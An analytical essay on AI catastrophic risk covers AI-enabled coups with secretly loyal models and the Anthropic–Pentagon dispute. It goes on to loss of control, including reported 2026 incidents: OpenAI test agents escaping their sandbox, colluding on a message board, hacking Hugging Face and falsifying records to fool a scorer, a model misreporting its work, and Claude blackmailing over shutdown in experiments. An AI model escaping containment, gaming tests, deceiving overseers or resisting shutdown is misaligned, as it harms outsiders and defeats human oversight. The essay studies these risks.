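Amodei mainly proposes export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests treating some large-scale surveillance, propaganda and offensive use of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. He thinks democracies should first forbid such abuses at home and then use that precedent to build the taboo.

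### How a small group could take over a democracy

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. According to Forethought, this is because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter therefore has to persuade many people, each of whom has reason to think the plot will fail. A few battalions can be enough to seize power if they keep the rest of the army from intervening, so a plotter would not have to automate the whole military.

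The report considers AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It describes such AI as far beyond the systems of April 2025 and notes wide disagreement about when, if ever, it will arrive. The report identifies three risk factors.

**A workforce loyal to one leader.** An institution that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whom the AI obeys, and it may face that decision without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict. The head of state can reasonably argue for this because he is formally the commander-in-chief. A rule that always puts the law first is also hard to write, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree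 about what the law is.

A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would seem ordinary until whoever it served gave an order. According to the report, executives of AI companies are the most likely culprits. If AI systems take over the work of building new models, an executive could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on.

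**Exclusive access to powerful capabilities.** AI that excels at strategy and hacking gives a group a much larger advantage if nobody else has it, because the advantages largely cancel out when everyone does. According to the report, access is likely to narrow in two ways. Rising costs and the advantage of using AI to improve AI could leave fewer companies or government projects at the frontier. Within each project, automation could also replace most of the employees who now use the best models, leaving only senior leaders with unrestricted access.

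The report's fictional Project Prometheus combines all three. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Nobody outside has comparable technology. Reeves comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He orders this, and each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers miss it because their tools are worse than his.

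The US military then buys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot override the machines.

Reeves gathers the means for a coup before he intends one, for reasons that seem sensible to him, and acts when he thinks the president is about to do something terrible. The coup also requires the government to create a single project, let Reeves do without his staff, trust his tests and then arm itself with his products. Preventing any one of these failures would probably stop the coup, and most of the report's recommendations try to do so.

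A president could also seize power without a robot army. He could replace civil servants with AI that carries out every directive, then enforce laws selectively against opponents, which governments often have the legal power to do but lack the staff for. He could use superior political advice from AI to win elections and dismantle checks on his office one at a time. This is familiar democratic backsliding, but with fewer people in a position to object. It seems easier to bring about than the Prometheus scenario because it needs less new technology and no single moment of open force.

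Of the three risk factors, secret loyalty had the least practical evidence when the report appeared. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until a trigger appears, but the report describes such deception as basic and easy to discover. It also says that building a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would then have been very difficult because it took a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it, so the danger depends on AI taking over that work.

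### Limits on official use

The most direct protection is to forbid governments from using AI in ways that would entrench their power. Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as wholly illegitimate. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution already restricts searches, but he thinks AI could make some lawful practices dangerous. For example, the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. This would once have been nearly useless because nobody could have sorted through the recordings. He supports new civil-liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

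Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder to regulate because democracies have legitimate uses for both. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive oversee the weapons. Forethought describes two ways to arrange this. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Or a large force could act only on orders that several officials approve, with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The report also suggests a possible ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

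Governments also need rules for less dramatic uses of AI. The report recommends that official AI systems follow the law and never serve a party's interests. Developers can write these rules into their contracts with governments and into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. AI companies need limits too, and Amodei suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda.

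### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can enforce such limits by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

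Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objected to surveillance on principle and to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. (The Trump administration now calls the defence department the Department of War.) Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said they would need guardrails that don't yet exist. The reliability argument will weaken as models improve, even though a reliable robot army would be more useful to someone plotting to seize power.

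Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was not interested in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a report on Newswav. But he argued that Anthropic's terms could jeopardise military operations and that no company should dictate how the department makes operational decisions, Common Dreams reported.

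There is a good democratic argument for this position. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and Forethought itself lists the leaders of AI projects among those most likely to stage a coup. But "any lawful use" offers no protection where the law has gaps, as it does for purchased data, or where the officials who want to do something also decide whether it is lawful.

After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic. In March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its contractors' work. One of the laws is meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, and no American company had publicly been labeled a risk under it before, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).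 Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found that it had gone much further to punish the company for criticising the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she noted inconsistencies, including that days before Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, he had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology.

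The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", whereas the law in the California case concerns adversaries, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people might die as a result.

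Some of this evidence is open to argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. But the evidence about the possible operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless the courts or the department change it.

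The dispute shows that limits set by contract bind only the company that insists on them, and a government can usually find another supplier. The appeals court's reasoning may also discourage suppliers from building refusals into military AI. Forethought wants such systems to refuse illegal orders, even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. The court did not settle whether suppliers may build in such refusals, because it was considering restrictions on uses that the department regards as lawful. But a supplier could reasonably worry that any refusal might count as a supply-chain risk.

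Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in the case. But in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on contracts negotiated privately between the military and a company, and that Congress has failed to pass the necessary laws.

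### What Congress has proposed

MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* compares bills that several senators introduced in 2026. Elissa Slotkin's would require a human to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons and forbid the use of AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". Adam Schiff's would keep a designated human commander in charge of any use of force, require records of how targets were chosen, and protect staff who report misuse. Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

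In June, Slotkin expected her limits to become part of the same bill. By mid-November Congress had still not passed it, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which also makes it hard for lawmakers to say what a ban would cover.

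Keeping a human in charge of each strike reduces mistakes and makes someone answerable for them. It does little against a coup, because the person who gives the orders may be the plotter. A law aimed at coups would also limit how many weapons one person can command, or require the consent of people who don't answer to that person. Schiff's bill comes closer to this where it protects whistleblowers and bans using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, such as political speech.

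### Several suppliers, audits and shared access

Rules can fail if someone has tampered with the AI meant to follow them. Forethought therefore recommends that armed forces buy from several suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal systems would face others that are not. But five drone manufacturers offer little protection if they all used the same company's AI to design their software, because a hidden loyalty or security flaw in that AI could end up in every drone.

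Auditors can check these systems for secret loyalties before deployment. They cannot rely on asking a model whom it serves, because its developers may have trained it to lie. Under the report's proposal, independent auditors would examine the model's internal workings, its training data and code, and the history of changes to that code. Such an audit may still fail if the developer's AI is much better than the auditors' own, as in the Prometheus story.

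Security inside the company can make tampering harder. Different teams can handle different stages of development, and several people can review each piece of code. A developer can also store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, which would reveal any later change to its parameters. Companies usually design security to stop outsiders and junior staff from doing damage, but these measures also have to work against the chief executive, who may have the authority to abolish them.

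Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if the means became available but would not spend years dismantling protections to get them. This is plausible but hard to test. Some safeguards, such as a contract that gives both the government and the company a veto, also can't be removed without other people's consent.

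Ordinary monitoring is less useful for detecting attempts to seize power than for detecting work on biological weapons. A single request for help with a pathogen can look suspicious, but much of the work behind a coup resembles lobbying or routine cybersecurity. The report recommends that companies keep logs, review them for patterns across many sessions, and take each user's job into account.

The remaining measure is to share powerful capabilities so that nobody has them alone, though how widely to share them depends on the capability. The report recommends usually giving the public access to AI that is good at strategy, because nobody gains a decisive advantage from an adviser that everyone has. Hacking tools would go first to people who defend critical systems. Employees and outside auditors would get the AI that does AI research, so that they could detect tampering, and several government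 bodies would oversee military research. Centralising development in one national project would make most of this harder, so the report advises against it unless other risks require it.

### Terrorists and misaligned models

These measures would do little to stop a lone terrorist. He has no officials or army to replace with AI, and limits on government surveillance don't restrict what he does. Buying military AI from several companies doesn't change what he can learn from any of them. Sharing dangerous capabilities too widely could help him, which is why Forethought would keep some of them within a group of trusted institutions.

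The measures also do little to make an AI system do what its developers intended. A rule that five officers and a judge must approve an order protects against a rogue general, but not against weapons that act without their approval. Using several suppliers offers some protection if their systems fail in different ways, though companies that train models by similar methods may produce similar faults. Off-switches that work without the AI's cooperation would help against both seizures of power and loss of control. Audits for hidden objectives would also help with both, although an auditor looking for loyalty to a chief executive may miss an objective that nobody chose.

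## Loss of control: the argument, the 2026 evidence and the remedies

When developers reward a model for good results during training, it may learn an objective that nobody chose. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sets out the argument that this could end in catastrophe. Slightly simplified, it has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will become capable enough to threaten humanity.
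2. Some of these systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Some systems with such goals will seek power in order to achieve them.
4. People will permanently lose the ability to correct or stop them.

### Capable systems with the wrong goals

According to Hadshar, a system would be dangerous in this way only if, besides being intelligent, it pursued goals consistently over long periods and knew that it was an AI and whether it was in training or in use. A system that can tell a test from real use can behave well during the test and badly once it is in use.

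Amodei thinks that his data centre of AI geniuses would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it tried. The best objection he knows is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He replies that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new ones, and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. He therefore thinks the argument depends mainly on whether such a system would try.

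A system may develop the wrong goal because it does what its designers literally asked for instead of what they meant, which researchers call specification gaming. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. A more serious case is a healthcare system in use in 2019, which its developers had trained to predict the cost of care. Black patients have worse access to care, so less money is spent on treating them. The system therefore rated them less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

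Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot, because the model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and differs from it only afterwards. For instance, a robot that always found the coffee machine on its left might have learned to go left instead of to find the coffee machine.

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, specification gaming was well documented, but the few examples of goal misgeneralisation were harmless and open to interpretation. It was unclear whether either problem could become extreme enough to cause a catastrophe. A wrong goal does great harm only if it looks right for long enough that someone puts the system in charge of something important. One experiment in the review gives some reason for concern, because when a goal was badly specified, more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers intended than weaker agents did, sometimes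 suddenly.

### Does training teach models to seek power?

In the strongest version of the argument, power-seeking is the expected result of training. Amodei rejects this version but summarises its reasoning as follows. Developers train a model on many kinds of task, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so training repeatedly rewards it. The model generalises from this and acquires either an inclination to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power in any task. It then treats the real world as another task and takes power at people's expense.

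Amodei objects that this is a vague argument about incentives, and that such arguments have a poor record of predicting how models generalise. The argument also assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and chooses methods only for how well they serve it. But Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they first learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and it can teach a model how to do a job as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned to work like a conscientious engineer might never consider seizing someone else's servers, even if doing so would help.

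Some sceptics dismiss the risk of losing control of AI because developers train models to do what people ask. They argue that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous, since there is nowhere for the impulse to come from. Amodei answers that developers have already seen models deceive, flatter, blackmail and cheat on tests without anyone intending it. He compares training to growing something rather than building it.

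His own claim is weaker than the pessimists' and easier to defend. Training is unpredictable and produces many strange behaviours. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as companies build models for longer tasks, and some of those will be destructive. In a sufficiently capable system, that could be enough for a catastrophe, even if the model never works out that power is useful. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players.

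The weaker argument also supports a weaker conclusion. Disaster would be likely if training reliably produced power-seeking, but this argument rests only on "some fraction" of strange behaviours being both coherent and destructive. It gives no basis for estimating whether that fraction is large or tiny.

Laboratory experiments show that such behaviour is possible. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown. Models from the other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After Claude cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if, Amodei writes, it had decided it was a "bad person". The researchers fixed this, counterintuitively, by telling Claude to cheat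 whenever it could and that doing so would help them understand the tasks.

Critics say researchers entrap models by placing them in artificial situations where bad behaviour is the logical next step. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. His reply is strongest for the cheating experiment, which used Anthropic's real training tasks. The blackmail experiment used an invented scenario, so it gives little idea of how often a model would blackmail someone in practice.

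### Could people still correct it?

Even a badly misaligned system might do little damage if other AI systems kept it in check, as people do with one another. Amodei doubts that this would work reliably. Systems that share training methods or are built on the same few base models could fail together, and even a few misaligned copies might do great damage if attack is easier than defence.

Companies also cannot rely on catching every problem before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when Anthropic was testing it. When Anthropic's researchers altered the internal workings of a test model so that it behaved as if nobody were evaluating it, it became more misaligned. A good test result may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested, though this doesn't mean that models routinely fake good behaviour.

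### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and off the internet. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

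METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

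The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test's makers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, and within hours, agents stuck on these had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work. But after reading a paper about the test, they expected the scorer to also check how they got each answer, so they went to Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing by trying to get around it.

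IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI describes both motives. METR's account is better evidence of motive than the traces left on Hugging Face's servers, because METR could compare the agents' actions with their reasoning. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result.

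The incident partly supports the sceptics who say that models do what training teaches them. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It found that agents had increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the July incident. But if so, training taught the agents behaviour that OpenAI did not want, which is what people who worry about misalignment expect.

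It also gives the pessimists some evidence about power-seeking. Some agents set their own tasks aside and collected passwords, access and other resources that might be useful to the group. In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking, and this looks like one, at least in a limited sense. But the agents were pursuing a test score, and neither METR nor OpenAI describes any plan by the agents to keep power after the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because METR did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Its investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

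METR found that agents had created false entries in about 7% of the records it examined. These all appeared to be small-scale tests. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the scorer rather than people. But the incident's investigators had to rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated tampering.

The agents' cooperation also weakens the idea that AI systems would keep one another in check. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their task. But OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

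People regained control, but it took time. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July, a security alert led the company to start shutting down the tests. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was.

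Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for more than a week. The catastrophic argument also requires that people still cannot stop the system after they notice what it is doing.

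California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in November. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer faces the same problem. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

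Bonta's explanation is compatible with misalignment, because poor precautions explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI concedes that it ran the test without many of the protections in its public products. When it later added the standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

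### Anthropic's tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and by September had disclosed a fourth incident. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which someone had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 read someone's personal information, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

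These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the OpenAI incident. Attacking a real company because the model confused it with the fictional one in its instructions is closer to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake. The cases still show that a model can harm outsiders during a test that its developers set up badly.

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what testers had authorised without checking with them first.

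The same model had become better at finishing its work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it is hard to balance staying within permitted limits against pushing through obstacles. The July agents had a more extreme version of this problem. They rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Companies cannot simply remove persistence through training, because customers want agents that persist.

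A smaller incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, fits Amodei's point about unpredictability. An agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects the cause was a safety measure, training meant to help models resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads).

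Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* covers his warning and the speculation it fed. When several American companies and the aviation regulator suffered computer failures in November, a cabinet secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

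### Training, inspecting and testing models

The most direct remedy is alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses Claude's constitution to guide the later stages of training. Anthropic prefers principles to detailed rules because it expects a stable character to carry over better to situations nobody foresaw. This follows from Amodei's view that a model can learn a good persona just as it can learn a bad one.

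In January, Amodei thought it was feasible to train Claude within the year to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. The breaches Anthropic has since disclosed make that goal look ambitious, even allowing for the badly configured tests.

OpenAI is training its models against the failures it found in July. It now rewards agents for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other exercises teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to stay within their permissions even when they come across someone's password. This should make the same failures less likely, but the email scripts show that training against one failure can produce another. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times.

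Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal workings. They look for patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to ideas a person would recognise, and then strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic has identified tens of millions of features in Claude and traced some of the circuits that connect them, including those Claude uses to answer questions that take several steps of reasoning.

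Interpretability research is appealing because a model's behaviour may look fine until circumstances change. Amodei compares it to opening a watch that still keeps time and finding a part that will soon fail. Anthropic already uses interpretability in audits before release to look for signs of deception, power-seeking or different behaviour under test. But Amodei claims only that it could in principle be used to predict what a model would do in a situation nobody can test. Finding many features in a model does not show that none of them is dangerous.

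Tests for deception are simpler. Testers can give an agent a job, ask what it did and compare its answer with the record. Evidence of this kind pointed to deception by GPT-6.1 Astra, so tests can catch deception even in a very capable model. But a failure is more informative than a pass, because a model that passes may have recognised the test.

### Stopping when something goes wrong

If tests reveal a serious problem, a developer can stop training or withhold the model. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Digital Trends reports that after another escape in September, the company paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI was responding to particular failures, whereas the debate over slowing AI development concerns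 the whole industry.

Halting works only if it happens quickly enough. OpenAI said in August that staff should pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI aims eventually to have severe problems trigger an automatic shutdown.

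A pause gives researchers time to correct a model, but they still need an alignment method that works. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the problem and use further training to reward the right behaviour. A pause also leaves less careful competitors free to continue, which is why Amodei thinks legislation is necessary.

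### Well-aligned models in the wrong hands

All these remedies address a model's own behaviour, so developers would need them even if no user meant any harm, as in the July test, which OpenAI staff set.

For the same reason, the remedies could succeed completely and still leave the other two dangers in place. Suppose a terrorist retrained an open-weight model to help him. An interpretability audit might confirm that it had no hidden goals and a test might show that it reported its work honestly, but neither would make it less useful to him.

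A dictator could use the same methods more systematically. His engineers could write a constitution that put loyalty to him first, train a model on it, and halt training whenever a test showed the model might disobey.

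## Why laws, agencies and companies handle the risks separately

Most laws and company policies on frontier AI list the dangers they cover. Nearly all of these lists include biological weapons, and most also include loss of control, usually under the same duties. Almost none include the seizure of power, so the widest gap in these documents is between that risk and the other two. Biological weapons and loss of control are treated separately mainly in the agencies and budgets that deal with them.

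### What the official lists contain

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a broad term that includes harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives them one way to comply. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who follow the code must always assess these four and then look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

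Concentration of power appears only among the examples that developers should draw on in that search, along with privacy, the environment and non-human welfare. Harmful manipulation comes closer to addressing AI-enabled authoritarianism, because it includes deceiving large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" in ways that could undermine democracy. It would cover AI propaganda, but not mass surveillance or an army of obedient machines.

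Early drafts of the code also listed infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, and that category could have covered a good deal of state surveillance. The European Commission mentioned fundamental rights in a press release on systemic risks, but the specific dangers it named were chemical or biological weapons and loss of control, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

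California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold. The text, as it appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". A risk qualifies if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

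- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A coup carried out with an obedient AI model would mostly fall outside this definition. If a general orders a drone army to seize the capital, the drones have not evaded anyone's control, and the general is overseeing them. The definition also focuses on a single incident, which fits a massacre better than the gradual dismantling of the courts.

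New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and covers the same three kinds of conduct as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

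OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company watches for dangerous capabilities in its own models. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a document about "specific regulatory obligations", so it has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the European code.

The newest text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it.

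| Text | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Named | Named | "Concentration of power" is an example to consider | No set number of casualties; includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" |
| SB 53, in AGORA's copy | Named | Named, as evading control | Not named | "More than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
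| RAISE Act, New York State Legislature | Named | Named, as evading control | Not named | "More than fifty people", or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Named, with chemical weapons | Partly, through AI self-improvement | No category | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Named, within CBRN | Named | No category | A set of tiers for each risk |
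| White House accord, quoted by The Western Journal | "Biosecurity" | Partly, through alignment and unintended hacking | Not named | None |

The table shows a clear pattern, but its six rows are not independent judgements, because New York followed California and one of OpenAI's documents follows the regulators. The International AI Safety Report 2026 provides some separate support, since its main headings cover biological misuse and loss of control but none is specifically about rulers. Every text in the table covers cyberattacks as well as biological weapons.

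### Whom a rule can bind

One reason for the omission is that a rule must apply to someone who can carry it out. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and AI developers can test models. Preventing a coup is largely up to armies, courts and legislatures, which a law about AI companies does not govern. The European code applies only to companies that provide models, so it is poorly suited to limiting how many drones a general may command. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

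This explains the treatment of armies but not of AI companies. Developers who test for biological uplift could also check whether someone had built a secret loyalty into a model. Forethought considers company executives the people most likely to build one in, and they are already within reach of these laws.

The European code partly brings these risks together by putting threats from people and from AI under the same security heading. Its glossary defines "insider threats" as hostile operations by people or AI with access to a company's sensitive resources. The examples include senior management and a model that copies out its own parameters.

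California's version is weaker. It requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Those protections could stop a rogue engineer, but a chief executive may be the person who decides what is authorised. New York also requires large, privately held developers to disclose who owns 5% or more of them, so a regulator would learn who might be able to give orders but not what those orders were.

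The need to specify whom a law applies to also gives lawmakers no reason to separate biological weapons from loss of control. For both risks, they most want to reach the developer, so the laws cover both in one definition and one set of reports.

### What a developer can test

According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological weapons easily meet these criteria. A company can give a model a virology exam or measure how much it helps a novice, and can decide in advance how to respond to a high score. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" score in biology or chemistry triggers tighter security and, for models that outsiders will use, safeguards against misuse, according to the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

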